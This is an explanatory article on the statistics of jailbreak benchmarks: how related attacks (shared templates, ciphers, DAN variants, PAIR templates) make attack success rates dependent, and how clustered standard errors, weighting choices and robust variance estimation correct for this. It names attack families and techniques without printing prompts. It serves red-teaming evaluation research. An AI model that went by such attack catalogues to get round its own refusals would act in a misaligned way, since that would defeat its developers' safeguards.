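# Aggregating results across related adversarial attacks: dependence, clustering and how to correct for it

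## Why are the attacks in a benchmark not independent?

Developers train AI language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak attack is a method of rewriting a harmful request so that the model complies. Researchers keep publishing new attacks, and benchmarks collect them and test them on a range of models. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the target model (the one under attack) to comply.

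Benchmarks then summarize results over attacks by reporting a model's average ASR, comparing one type of attack with another, or counting the attacks that pass some bar. Adding attacks makes such a summary more reliable only if each attack brings new evidence. Many attacks come from the same paper, work by the same mechanism or fill in the same template, and the twentieth variant of a template adds little to the first nineteen. Related attacks tend to succeed or fail together, which makes their results dependent. An average over dependent results is usually less precise than an average over the same number of independent ones, so a standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) that ignores the dependence is too small.

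Meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines results from many studies, has long dealt with this problem because one study often contributes several results. Its two main remedies are robust variance estimation, which corrects the standard error, and multilevel models, which build the grouping of the results into the analysis itself. Both also work for attacks, and the few concepts they rely on are easiest to see in a small example.

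### Attacks, judges and success rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak test formally. The tester starts with a list of harmful requests. An attack transforms each request into a new prompt, and the target model produces a response. A judge takes the response and the original request and returns 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. The ASR of one attack on one target model is the average of these scores over the requests.

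A benchmark repeats this for every attack and every target model, with the same requests and normally the same judge. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, for example, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks against 10 target models. They took the requests from the AdvBench list and used the language model GPT-4o as the judge. With all 520 AdvBench requests, the full table would have 156,000 cells, but readers normally see only 300 success rates, one for each pair of attack and model.

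Each of those rates is an estimate. If one attack scores 65% and another 40%, the first did better in that test. But as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, calling it the better attack is a claim about something the tester never observes, namely the probability of success over the whole population of requests that the list represents, under a correct definition of success. Statisticians call this the estimand, the quantity that a reported number should estimate.

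People usually also generalize an average over attacks to similar attacks outside the benchmark, including ones that nobody has written yet. Whether the benchmark's attacks are related matters for this generalization, but not if someone wants only the average of those particular attacks.

### What the attacks share

A measured ASR is the sum of the attack's true success rate and a measurement error. As long as the errors have nothing to do with the true rates, the covariance of two measured ASRs (the degree to which they deviate from their averages in the same direction) is a sum as well:

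covariance of measured ASRs = covariance of true rates + covariance of errors

Sharing a template, ancestor, mechanism or paper makes attacks' true success rates similar. This is clearest with templates. Suppose six attacks put each request into the same template with slightly different wording. If the developer has trained the target model to recognize that template, all six will probably fail.

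Attacks can also be related more loosely, through shared ancestry, because people copy an attack that works and change it. *Do Anything Now* (2023) studied jailbreak prompts that circulated online and sorted them into 131 communities of similar text. Most communities were small, but eleven had nine or more members, and one of those held the original DAN prompt and its close variants. Biologists who pool results from several species have a similar problem, because related species tend to respond alike. *Meta-evaluation of meta-analysis* treats this dependence through common descent as unique to biology, but the DAN lineage gives some reason to doubt that.

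Attacks can also share a mechanism without sharing any text. A family is a group of attacks that a taxonomy assigns to the same mechanism. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. The borders between families are not sharp, since attackers often combine techniques. Fang and colleagues classify attacks by both how they search for a prompt and how they package the request, so two attacks can match on one dimension and differ on the other.

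Attacks from one paper often share a central idea, default settings and their authors' habits. *Ecological meta‐analyses often produce unwarranted results* describes a similar pattern in ecology, where results from one paper often concern the same species or locality and come from experiments that the same people designed.

Related attacks can still differ in their results. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) studies two attack families on three open-source target models and argues that ASR varies substantially with an attack's settings. When averaging results, each setting that a benchmark runs and scores separately counts as a separate attack. The variants form a cluster, which is a set of attacks whose results one expects to be correlated because they share a paper, template or mechanism.

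When attacks share requests and a judge, their measurement errors are correlated, but their true success rates are unaffected. The request list is a sample, and if by chance it contains many requests that models answer readily, every attack looks somewhat stronger than it is. The effect can be large. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a logistic model of attack success in which the variance between prompts was 3.67 and the variance between participants was 0.43. Logistic models conventionally assign a variance of 3.29 to chance, so differences between prompts account for about half of the variance that the model's other predictors leave unexplained. A hundred more attacks tested on the same list would have the same error. Much of it cancels when two attacks are compared, though, because both were tested on the same easy and hard requests.

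The judge can shift results just as much. In a test reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Llama 2 answered each unmodified harmful request 100 times, and the ASR was 100% under one judging method and 50% under another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy depends on the combination of attack and target model, so judging errors do not shift all ASRs equally. Attacks that produce similar-looking responses may therefore share the judge's mistakes, as well as having similar true rates. Shared software is another possible source of common error. In Fang and colleagues' system, reusable code makes up 82.5% of the average attack module, so a fault in that code could affect many attacks at once.

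Att  results on the same target model are dependent when they are used to draw conclusions about AI models in general, because a weak target raises the true success rates of all the attacks on it. If the conclusion is only about that one model, its general weakness is part of what the average estimates and creates no dependence between attacks.

*Quantitative evidence synthesis*, a guide to meta-analysis for environmental scientists, makes the same distinction between true effects and errors. Experiments in one study that each use their own subjects tend to have similar true effects, while results that come from the same subjects or use the same control group have correlated errors. According to the guide, ignoring the dependence is unlikely to bias the overall estimate, but it makes the standard error too small and produces too many false positives. In jailbreak benchmarks, the estimate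 may be biased as well. *Do Anything Now* suggests that users spread and vary the prompts that have proved effective. Large clusters would then tend to be successful ones, and a simple average would give them more weight than small clusters, so choosing how to average is a separate problem from correcting the standard error.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks, nineteen of them ciphers

A collection of jailbreaks from May 2026 shows how these ties overlap. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Their main outcome was how much accuracy a model loses on harmless biology and science questions when the questions arrive in jailbroken form, rather than ASR. Averaging over related attacks raises the same problem for both measures.

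Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 use ciphers, and the other nine rely on techniques such as role play and prompt injection. Fifteen of the 28 came from Anthropic's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses, five from red-teaming organizations, and eight from named publications or individuals. Only five of those eight share a publication with another attack, three from one paper and two from another. Grouping by paper therefore makes the attacks look almost independent, even though two thirds of them share a mechanism. The grouping by mechanism is also slightly ambiguous, since the catalog lists encoding among the mechanisms of 20 attacks, one more than the official count of ciphers.

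There is some evidence that the accuracy losses from different ciphers rise and fall together across models. Zhu and colleagues plotted eight representative attacks and found that the loss from ciphers shrank gradually as models became more capable, while the loss from the other attacks dropped sharply after the weakest model and then stayed near zero. Averaged over the whole collection, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Most of the attacks averaged were ciphers, so a collection with fewer of them could well have given different figures. Ciphers still differ from one another, and Haiku 4.5 failed to decode several that the stronger Opus 4.5 could read.

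The total of 28 also depends on what counts as one attack. A single optimization run of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method, produced 135 variants. Zhu and colleagues picked one variant at random for each question and counted all 135 as one attack. Counting each variant separately would have raised the total to 162 attacks, probably without adding much information.

### A twelve-attack example

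The artificial data below describe twelve attacks on one target model, in two families. Six attacks in family A fill in the same template, and the other six attacks each come from a separate paper.

| Attack | Family | Origin | Cluster | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | shared template | 1 | 76 |
| A2 | A | shared template | 1 | 78 |
| A3 | A | shared template | 1 | 80 |
| A4 | A | shared template | 1 | 80 |
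| A5 | A | shared template | 1 | 82 |
| A6 | A | shared template | 1 | 84 |
| A7 | A | separate paper | 2 | 40 |
| A8 | A | separate paper | 3 | 30 |
| B1 | B | separate paper | 4 | 30 |
| B2 | B | separate paper | 5 | 35 |
| B3 | B | separate paper | 6 | 45 |
| B4 | B | separate paper | 7 | 50 |

The example at first ignores sampling error and treats each ASR as the attack's true success rate, as if the benchmark had unlimited requests and a judge that made no errors. (With 100 independent requests, an ASR of 50% would have a standard error of 5 percentage points.) All the dependence in the table is therefore between true success rates.

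The simple average of the twelve results is 59.2%. Six of the attacks use the same template, so that template gets half the weight, and those six results lie within eight points of each other. The twelve results therefore probably provide less evidence than twelve independent results would.

### From correlation to an effective number of attacks

The variance of a sum of results equals the sum of their individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs of different results. The average of n results is their sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n². We assume that every ASR has the same variance σ², that two attacks in the same cluster have correlation r, and that attacks in different clusters have correlation zero.

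The n individual variances add up to nσ². A cluster of m attacks contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair contributes rσ². Writing Σ for a sum over clusters, this gives

variance of the average = (σ²/n²) × [n + r Σm(m − 1)]

The cluster sizes add up to n, so Σm(m − 1) equals Σm² − n, and the expression simplifies to

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + r(Σm²/n − 1)]

The factor σ²/n is the variance the average would have if the attacks were independent. The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies that variance. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term in survey research in 1965. A similar sum of squared cluster sizes appears in *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials*, on medical trials where some participants belong to groups and others do not, much as some attacks are related to others and some are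 not.

The correlation r is called the intraclass correlation. Suppose that each attack's ASR is the sum of an overall average, a deviation shared by its whole cluster, and a deviation of its own. Two attacks in the same cluster share only the cluster's deviation, so their covariance is the variance between clusters. Their correlation r is this covariance divided by the total variance, so r is also the share of the variance that lies between clusters. *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss* gives both interpretations of r for medical trials. When r is 0, attacks in the same cluster are no more alike than any two attacks, and when r is 1, they all have the same ASR.

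The effective number of attacks is n divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent attacks whose average would be equally precise. In the example, the template cluster contributes 36 to Σm² and the six single attacks contribute 1 each, for a total of 42. Dividing by n = 12 gives 3.5, so the design effect is 1 + (3.5 − 1)r, or 1 + 2.5r. The table applies the same formula to the 28 jailbreaks, grouped either by paper or with all the ciphers as one cluster.

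| Attacks and clusters | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-attack example, seven clusters | 12 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 28 jailbreaks, clusters by paper | 28 | 24.5 | 21.8 |
| 28 jailbreaks, 19 ciphers as one cluster | 28 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

At r = 1, the seven clusters count as only 3.4 independent attacks because the simple average gives the template cluster six times the weight of any other. The two rows for the 28 jailbreaks differ only in how the attacks are grouped into clusters, so the grouping rule needs a good justification.

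When all clusters have the same size m, the design effect reduces to 1 + (m − 1)r. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this formula to the prompts in safety benchmarks, which often derive from a modest number of templates. Even weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. At r = 0.1, clusters of 25 prompts give a design effect of 3.4 and leave about 29% of the nominal sample size. Kaur uses the mean cluster size for m, which is risky when sizes differ. In the twelve-attack example, the mean is 1.7, and using it would give an effective number of 7 at r = 1 instead of 3.4.

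Kaur also warns against treating an effective number as a real sample size. It describes how precise an average is, and an effective number of 5.3 attacks cannot be used in an exact formula that requires a whole number of independent trials.

Values of r can be high in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) generates questions about industrial maintenance from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. It reports intraclass correlations between 0.87 and 0.91 across 30 models and a design effect of about 40, so its thousands of questions carry only as much information as roughly 130 independent ones. At a score of 75%, the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and three leading models that finished within one point of each other can no longer be distinguished. These correlations are between questions and do not carry over to attacks, but a template produces attacks in a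 similar way, by filling in variations on a common pattern.

### The clustered standard error

The design effect requires a value for r. A clustered standard error does without one, because it uses the deviations in the data directly. Social scientists developed the technique, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought it to the evaluation of language models. His clusters consisted of questions, for instance several questions about one passage of text, or one question in several languages. With attacks in place of questions, the formula is

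clustered standard error = √[ s²/n + (1/n²) × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) ]

Here yᵢ and yⱼ are the ASRs of two attacks, and ȳ and s² are the mean and sample variance of the ASRs across all attacks. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different attacks in the same cluster. Without the sum, the formula gives the standard error for independent results.

If the attacks in a cluster are unrelated, one will often lie above the average ASR when another lies below it. Some products of their deviations from the average are then positive and some negative, so they roughly cancel and the standard error stays near its value under independence. If the attacks in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In the extreme case, all the attacks in a cluster have the same ASR, and the cluster counts as a single observation. Miller calls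 this a "sliding scale", and a benchmark's position on it depends on the data.

Knowing only that a test's questions are clustered gives little indication of how much precision it loses. Miller compared clustered with ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three question-and-answer tests. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on the reading test DROP, 1.88 times on the multilingual mathematics test MGSM and only 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, which is about 3.5 for MGSM. Miller lists 2,500 MGSM questions in 250 clusters, and with ten questions in each, this implies an r of about 0.28.

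In the twelve-attack example, the ordinary standard error is 6.5 percentage points and the clustered standard error is 11.5. The whole increase comes from the template cluster, whose six attacks are all between 17 and 25 points above the average. The single attacks add nothing to the increase because the clustered formula adds terms only for pairs of attacks in the same cluster.

Later work builds on Miller's formula. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) relates it to a model that includes a random deviation for each cluster. The two approaches agree when every cluster has the same internal correlation. When that correlation differs between clusters, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the model estimates a pooled value. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, computes its confidence intervals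 by resampling whole clusters.

The technique can have far fewer clusters to work with when it is applied to attacks instead of questions. Miller counts 588 clusters in DROP, while the twelve-attack example has seven. With so few clusters, the formula tends to give a standard error that is still too small, and robust variance estimation adds corrections for that.

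## Which average should a benchmark report?

A clustered standard error changes the uncertainty around an average but not the average itself. In the twelve-attack example, that average is 59.2%, but weighting the seven clusters equally gives 44.3%. Measurement error cannot explain the 15-point gap, because the example treats every ASR as the attack's true success rate. The two averages answer different questions, and whoever runs a benchmark has to choose between them before estimating the uncertainty.

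### Equal attacks, equal clusters or equal families

Any average over attacks gives each attack a weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal-attack weights, each of n attacks gets 1/n. With equal-cluster weights, each cluster gets the same total weight, which is split equally among its attacks. Equal-family weights give each family the same total weight but don't specify how to divide it within the family, so the table shows two versions.

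| Weighting | All attacks (%) | Family A (%) | Family B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attacks | 59.2 | 68.8 | 40 |
| Equal clusters | 44.3 | 50 | 40 |
| Equal families, equal attacks within each | 54.4 | 68.8 | 40 |
| Equal families, equal clusters within each | 45 | 50 | 40 |

Weighting clusters equally, rather than attacks, reduces the template's share of the weight in family A from three quarters to one third, which lowers the family's average by almost 19 points. Family B stays at 40% because each of its clusters has only one attack.

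The equal-attack average is the chance that an attack picked at random from the benchmark's list succeeds. A company might want that number if its users sent a similar mix of attacks, with one template behind about half of them. The equal-cluster average suits a researcher who wants to predict how well an attack from the next paper will work, since that attack will probably start a new cluster. Equal-family weights could suit a developer who maintains a separate defense against each mechanism and wants to know how well a typical defense works.

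The size of the gap between the first two averages depends on whether large clusters are more successful than small ones:

equal-attack average − equal-cluster average = covariance of cluster size and cluster ASR / average cluster size

A cluster's ASR is the average over its attacks. The covariance is the average, over clusters, of the product of two deviations from the mean, one for cluster size and one for ASR. In the example, dividing the covariance of 25.5 by the average cluster size of 1.71 gives the difference of 14.9 points. If size and success were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and both weightings would give the same result.

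Statisticians who analyze medical trials call such a relationship "informative cluster size". *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a fictional trial in which a treatment has an effect of 5 in three small clusters of 10 participants and an effect of 1 in three large clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 over participants and 3 over clusters. The trial itself can create this relationship, for instance if the clusters that treat people best also recruit the most participants. Similarly, a jailbreak that works may attract more variants.

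Kahan and colleagues also warn that researchers who pick a method for technical reasons may answer a question they did not mean to ask. In the twelve-attack example, a researcher could make this mistake by choosing the equal-cluster average for its smaller standard error, which is 6.6 percentage points (the standard deviation of the seven cluster ASRs, 17.4, divided by √7), compared with 11.5 for the equal-attack average. The two averages measure different quantities. A multilevel model, which sets its weights partly from the intraclass correlation, generally matches neither average when cluster size is informative.

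Equal-attack weights also make the result easy to change. If someone added four more variants of the template, each with an ASR of 80%, the equal-attack average would rise from 59.2% to 64.4%, although the target model would be no weaker. The equal-cluster average would stay at 44.3%, but it depends on how the attacks are grouped into clusters.

The choice of what to include can also change the average. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports an average ASR of 68.3% for eight attacks on three models, as judged by a search for refusal phrases. Including the unmodified requests as a ninth row lowers the average to 62.1%.

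### No weighting is correct without a population

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the quantity an attack success rate (ASR) estimates depends on a threat model. Their threat model specifies what counts as a successful response, which population of harmful requests is of interest, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. The tester must also decide how to combine several attempts at the same request into one verdict. Changing any of these can change the estimand, even if the result is still called an ASR.

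Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of two ASRs meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence: it must make sense to compare the two estimands. They discuss a study that reported an ASR of 89% for one attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for another, GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the study used the highest-scoring of 392 responses to each request, while for GCG it used a single response. A request that succeeds on 1% of responses would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

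The other condition is measurement validity: each ASR has to measure its own estimand accurately. For a single response per request, they show that

expected ASR = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

where α is the true success probability and the two rates describe the judge. Suppose α is 50% for two target models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it recognizes 90% of the successes on one model and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, the expected ASR is 60%. On the other model, a different mix of errors with the same overall accuracy can give 46%. The models would seem to differ in safety when only the judge's errors differ.

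Conceptual coherence bears directly on weights. The threat model of Chouldechova and colleagues includes a distribution over requests. An average over attacks needs a distribution over attacks as well, and its estimand is

average success probability = Σ wₐαₐ

Here αₐ is the success probability of attack a, and wₐ is that attack's share of the population. Equal-attack and equal-cluster weights are two guesses at wₐ. Without a stated population, there are no true shares to compare them with, so neither 59.2% nor 44.3% is the correct answer, although both are calculated correctly. Kaur makes the general point that a harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol as well as the model.

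The population could be the attacks that a deployed model receives, with weights taken from its usage logs. It could also be the attacks that researchers will publish next year. "All possible variants of known templates" is a poor choice, because anyone can generate more variants and change the shares. Chouldechova and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about comparing ASRs between risk areas, such as adult content and crime. They consider the comparison reasonable if the requests reflect what users of a deployed system ask, but much less so if a dataset's developers came up with them by fairly arbitrary rules.

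### The attacks tested, or attacks like them

The average of 59.2% can be a statement about the twelve tested attacks or about attacks of that kind in general.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, draws the same distinction for test questions. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as a model's performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as its performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, shows both for several language models on the science test GPQA-Diamond. The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

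The shared template does not affect a statement about the twelve tested attacks, because the list is fixed. Uncertainty comes only from the requests and the judge. The 100 independent requests contribute a standard error of less than 5 percentage points to the average of 59.2%, and adding more requests would shrink that error toward zero.

A statement about attacks of this kind is different, because another benchmark might have contained other templates. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2023) shows that correlation within a group is not by itself a good reason to cluster standard errors, although economics researchers often cluster for that reason. If a researcher draws units at random from the entire population and averages them, the ordinary standard error is right, however similar the units within a cluster are, and the clustered one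 can be far too large. Cluster-level uncertainty arises when the sample contains some clusters and misses others entirely.

If benchmark developers drew twelve jailbreaks at random from a complete catalog, the ordinary standard error would be appropriate for the catalog's equal-attack average, even if several of the twelve shared a template. In practice, developers collect attacks from papers and online communities, which is much closer to sampling clusters because a template is often included with several variants or not at all.

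The fraction of all clusters that the sample contains also matters. For the equal-cluster average, if the k clusters are a random sample from K and there is no measurement error,

standard error = (s/√k) × √(1 − k/K)

where s is the standard deviation of the cluster ASRs. With the seven clusters of the example, the standard error is 6.6 points if K is very large, 4.7 points if there are only 14 clusters in the world, and zero if these seven are all there are. In the last case the two statements coincide.

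Abadie and colleagues showed how much this can matter by estimating the relationship between college attendance and earnings in US census data on 2.6 million people. Clustering by state made the standard error about 23 times as large as the ordinary one. But the data included every state. Their own method, which accounts for this and for how college attendance varies between and within states, gave a standard error about three times the ordinary one.

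Readers cannot tell from a benchmark's results how many clusters it leaves out because, as Abadie and colleagues point out, such information has to come from outside the sample. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so it seems safer to assume that a benchmark contains a small fraction of the relevant clusters and to use the full cluster-level uncertainty for claims about attacks of this kind. Even then, the standard error treats the clusters as a random sample, so it does not correct for the bias that arises when authors mostly collect attacks that are famous or easy to run.

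### Does one working attack make averages irrelevant?

A security specialist might object that averages do not matter, since an attacker needs only one attack that works. Goodfellow (2018) raises this objection for image classifiers in *New CleverHans Feature*, imagining one with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The average is 38%, but an attacker would use the third attack, so the defense has failed. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes the related criticism that average-case results leave out the cases that are easiest to attack.

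An alternative is the ASR of the best single attack, which is 84% in the twelve-attack example. It can still understate the danger, because an attacker can use different attacks for different requests. In Goodfellow's extreme case, each of 100 attacks would break a different one of 100 requests. The best single attack would have an ASR of 1%, but together they would break every request. He therefore recommends measuring the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the same advice, but adds that in practice the strongest attack's result is often very close to this combined figure.

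The objection holds for an attacker who can try many attacks and see which ones work, but not every attacker can do this. Goodfellow mentions services that ban an account when it appears to be trying several attacks, and attackers who have too little time. If an attacker gets only one try and does not know which attack is best, the relevant number is an average over the attacks they might choose.

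Worst-case figures also depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. Chouldechova and colleagues note that both the highest ASR of any single attack and the share of requests broken by at least one attack generally increase with the number of attacks tried. A model can therefore look weaker simply because its testers tried more attacks. With enough attempts, the figures may approach 100% for every model and stop distinguishing between them. As Kaur explains, a procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether a given model is safe.

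### Dependence in the share of requests broken

Dependence matters for the worst case too, but at the level of individual requests. Take two attacks that each have an ASR of 80%. If their successes are independent, both fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of requests, so together they break 96%. If they succeed on exactly the same requests, together they break only 80%. More generally,

share broken by at least one = 96% − 16% × φ

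where φ is the correlation between the two attacks' successes across requests. This differs from the intraclass correlation r, which concerns the attacks' overall ASRs. Two variants can have identical ASRs and still succeed on different requests.

ASRs alone therefore do not determine the combined share. The six template attacks in the example would together break 84% of requests if the weaker ones succeeded only where the strongest did, and more than 99.9% if their successes were independent. A tester needs the result for each request to know which figure is closer to the truth.

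Maple and colleagues proposed two measures in May 2026 for attacks that come in many variants. Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one tested variant breaks. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best variant with the average one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A VSM of 0 means all variants do equally well, and a value near 1 means the best variant is far from typical. For example, an attack with a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 averages 16%, while one with a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 averages 40%. Maple and colleagues regard the best ASR as the correct summary of the strongest single variant, and they want authors to keep reporting it, with the other measures next to it.

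PAIR, an automated attack, was tested on 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, using three templates and one to three rounds of refinement. The table shows the results after three rounds. The last row is this report's calculation, from those results, of how many requests the three templates would break between them if their successes were independent.

| After three rounds | Mistral-7B (%) | Qwen3-0.6B (%) |
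|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 53 | 61 |
| Logical Appeal | 55 | 64 |
| Authority Endorsement | 69 | 75 |
| Mean of the three | 59 | 66.7 |
| Union Coverage | 88 | 93 |
| Expected under independence | 93.4 | 96.5 |

The best template's ASR is well below Union Coverage here, by 19 points on Mistral-7B and 18 on Qwen3-0.6B. The templates come from one paper and have fairly similar ASRs, but their successes overlap only slightly more than those of independent attacks would.

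Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement each other. They may, but three templates also give the attacker three attempts, and repetition alone can break more requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that, under the same judge, Llama 2's ASR on unmodified requests was 0% with one try per request and 50% with 100. Comparing the three templates with three runs of one PAIR template would show how much of the gain comes from using different templates.

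The number of variants also affects the result. Maple and colleagues tested 36 settings of another attack, bijection learning, on Mistral-7B. The mean ASR was 15.9% and the best setting reached 81%, but at least one setting succeeded on each of the 100 requests.

The VSM also depends on how attacks are weighted, because it contains a mean. For PAIR, Maple and colleagues report a VSM of 0.425 on Mistral-7B and 0.312 on Qwen3-0.6B, using all nine combinations of template and number of rounds. Using only the three-round results in the table would give 0.145 and 0.111. The best ASR is the same in both calculations, but the nine combinations include weaker settings with fewer rounds, which lower the mean. In the twelve-attack example, the VSM is 0.30 with the equal-attack mean and 0.47 with the equal-cluster mean. Maple and colleagues ask authors to state the distribution of variants behind the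 mean. For a collection of related attacks, this again means choosing a population.

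## How does robust variance estimation correct the standard error?

Robust variance estimation (RVE) provides a standard error that allows for related attacks, whatever weights the developers of a benchmark have chosen. It takes the residuals, which are the gaps between the attacks' results and the average (or the regression line), and adds them up within each cluster. The developers don't need to know how strongly the attacks in a cluster are correlated. However, RVE needs a fair number of clusters. Family A in the twelve-attack example has only three clusters, too few for even the corrected version of RVE to provide much information.

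### From studies to clusters of attacks

*Robust variance estimation in metaregression with dependent effect size estimates* (Hedges, Tipton and Johnson, 2010) introduced the method to meta-analysis to handle studies that report several related effects. A trial of a therapy for depression, for example, may measure depression on three scales. The three results are correlated because they come from the same patients, but the published paper rarely gives the size of the correlation.

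In the conference talk *Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates*, Hedges (2010) reviewed the older options. Analysts could ignore the dependence, which he said is often a bad idea. They could combine each study's results into one, which hides any differences within the study. Or they could model all the correlations explicitly, which is best in theory but requires covariances that are almost always unknown. Analysts therefore have to guess them, which is tedious in large datasets.

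RVE can be applied to a benchmark by treating each cluster of attacks as a study and each attack's ASR as an effect size (a study's estimate of how well a treatment works). The effect size can also be the attack's gain, which is its ASR minus the baseline, the share of unmodified requests with which the target model complies. The gain shows what the attack adds, but all the gains on one target model share the same baseline. If the measured baseline is 3 points too high, every gain is 3 points too low. The baseline cancels when two attacks on the same target model are compared, so the choice between ASR and gain matters mainly for averages and for comparisons between target models.

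### The sandwich formula

Analysts usually apply RVE to a meta-regression, a regression in which the effect sizes are the outcome. With attacks from two families, it could be

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the measured ASR of attack i, and xᵢ is 0 for family A and 1 for family B. The coefficient β₀ is then the average of family A, and β₁ is the difference between the two families' averages. The term uᵢ is the deviation of the attack's true success rate from its family's average, and εᵢ is the measurement error. Leaving out β₁xᵢ gives a plain average.

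The average is the easiest case to derive. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the estimate is b = Σwᵢyᵢ. Provided that attacks in different clusters are independent, its exact variance is

variance of b = Σ wᵢwₖ × covariance of yᵢ and yₖ

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of attacks in the same cluster, including each attack paired with itself. The template cluster alone has six variances and 15 different covariances, far too many to estimate from six results. RVE replaces each of them with a product of residuals, eᵢeₖ, where eᵢ = yᵢ − b. The products within a cluster add up to a square, which gives

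robust variance of b = Σ (weighted sum of the residuals in a cluster)²

with one term for each cluster. With equal weights, this is almost the same as Miller's clustered standard error, which only scales the squared deviations of the individual attacks slightly differently.

A single product of residuals is a very poor estimate of a covariance. Hedges argues that only the weighted sum of the covariances over all clusters enters the variance, so the individual covariances do not matter. The errors in that sum average out as the number of clusters grows. Adding attacks to each cluster does not help in the same way, and the proof requires a limit on how many results one cluster can contribute.

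With several coefficients, the same idea takes a matrix form:

robust variance = M × (Σ XⱼᵀWⱼeⱼeⱼᵀWⱼXⱼ) × M, where M = (Σ XⱼᵀWⱼXⱼ)⁻¹

- Xⱼ describes the attacks in cluster j. It has one row per attack and one column per coefficient, so in the example above each row contains a 1 and the attack's value of x.
- Wⱼ contains the weights.
- eⱼ is the column of residuals for the cluster, and eⱼeⱼᵀ is the table of all their products, which stands in for the unknown covariances. (The ᵀ turns a column into a row.)
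- M depends only on the weights and on the characteristics of the attacks. It converts the sum in the middle into variances and covariances of the coefficients.

This is called a sandwich estimator because M appears on both sides. The square root of each of its diagonal entries is the standard error of one coefficient.

### Working models and the weights they produce

RVE accepts any weights, but some give a more precise estimate than others. The most precise weights would come from the true covariances. Since these are unknown, analysts use a working model, a provisional guess about the dependence. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2021), in *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation*, describe the two original models and add a combined one. In terms of attacks, they make these assumptions:

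| Working model | True success rates within a cluster | Measurement errors within a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated effects | The same, apart from what the regression explains | Correlated |
| Hierarchical effects | Similar but not identical | Independent |
| Correlated and hierarchical effects | Similar but not identical | Correlated |

The combined model seems the natural choice for a jailbreak benchmark because variants of a template have somewhat different true success rates and are tested on the same requests.

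A wrong working model makes the estimate less precise but does not invalidate the standard error. Fisher and Tipton (2015) explain in *robumeta* that a traditional meta-analysis uses the assumed variances both to set the weights and to calculate the standard error, so a wrong assumption makes the standard error wrong too. RVE uses them only to set the weights. If the assumption is poor, the residuals reflect the extra variation in the estimate, and the standard error includes it.

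Pustejovsky and Tipton checked this with simulated meta-analyses of 30 or 60 studies. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, even when the working model was far from the truth. Using the combined model instead of the correlated-effects model reduced the typical error of the coefficients by 10% to 50% for predictors that vary within studies, but made little difference for predictors that vary only between studies. They did not test very unbalanced data, where one study contributes many more results than the others, and they say such data need further investigation. Family A is unbalanced in this way, because six of its eight attacks come from one template.

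There is another complication for benchmarks, because the working model can change which average the analysis estimates. In the original version of RVE, the weight of each attack is

- correlated effects: 1 / [m × (τ² + v)]
- hierarchical effects: 1 / (τ² + ω² + v)

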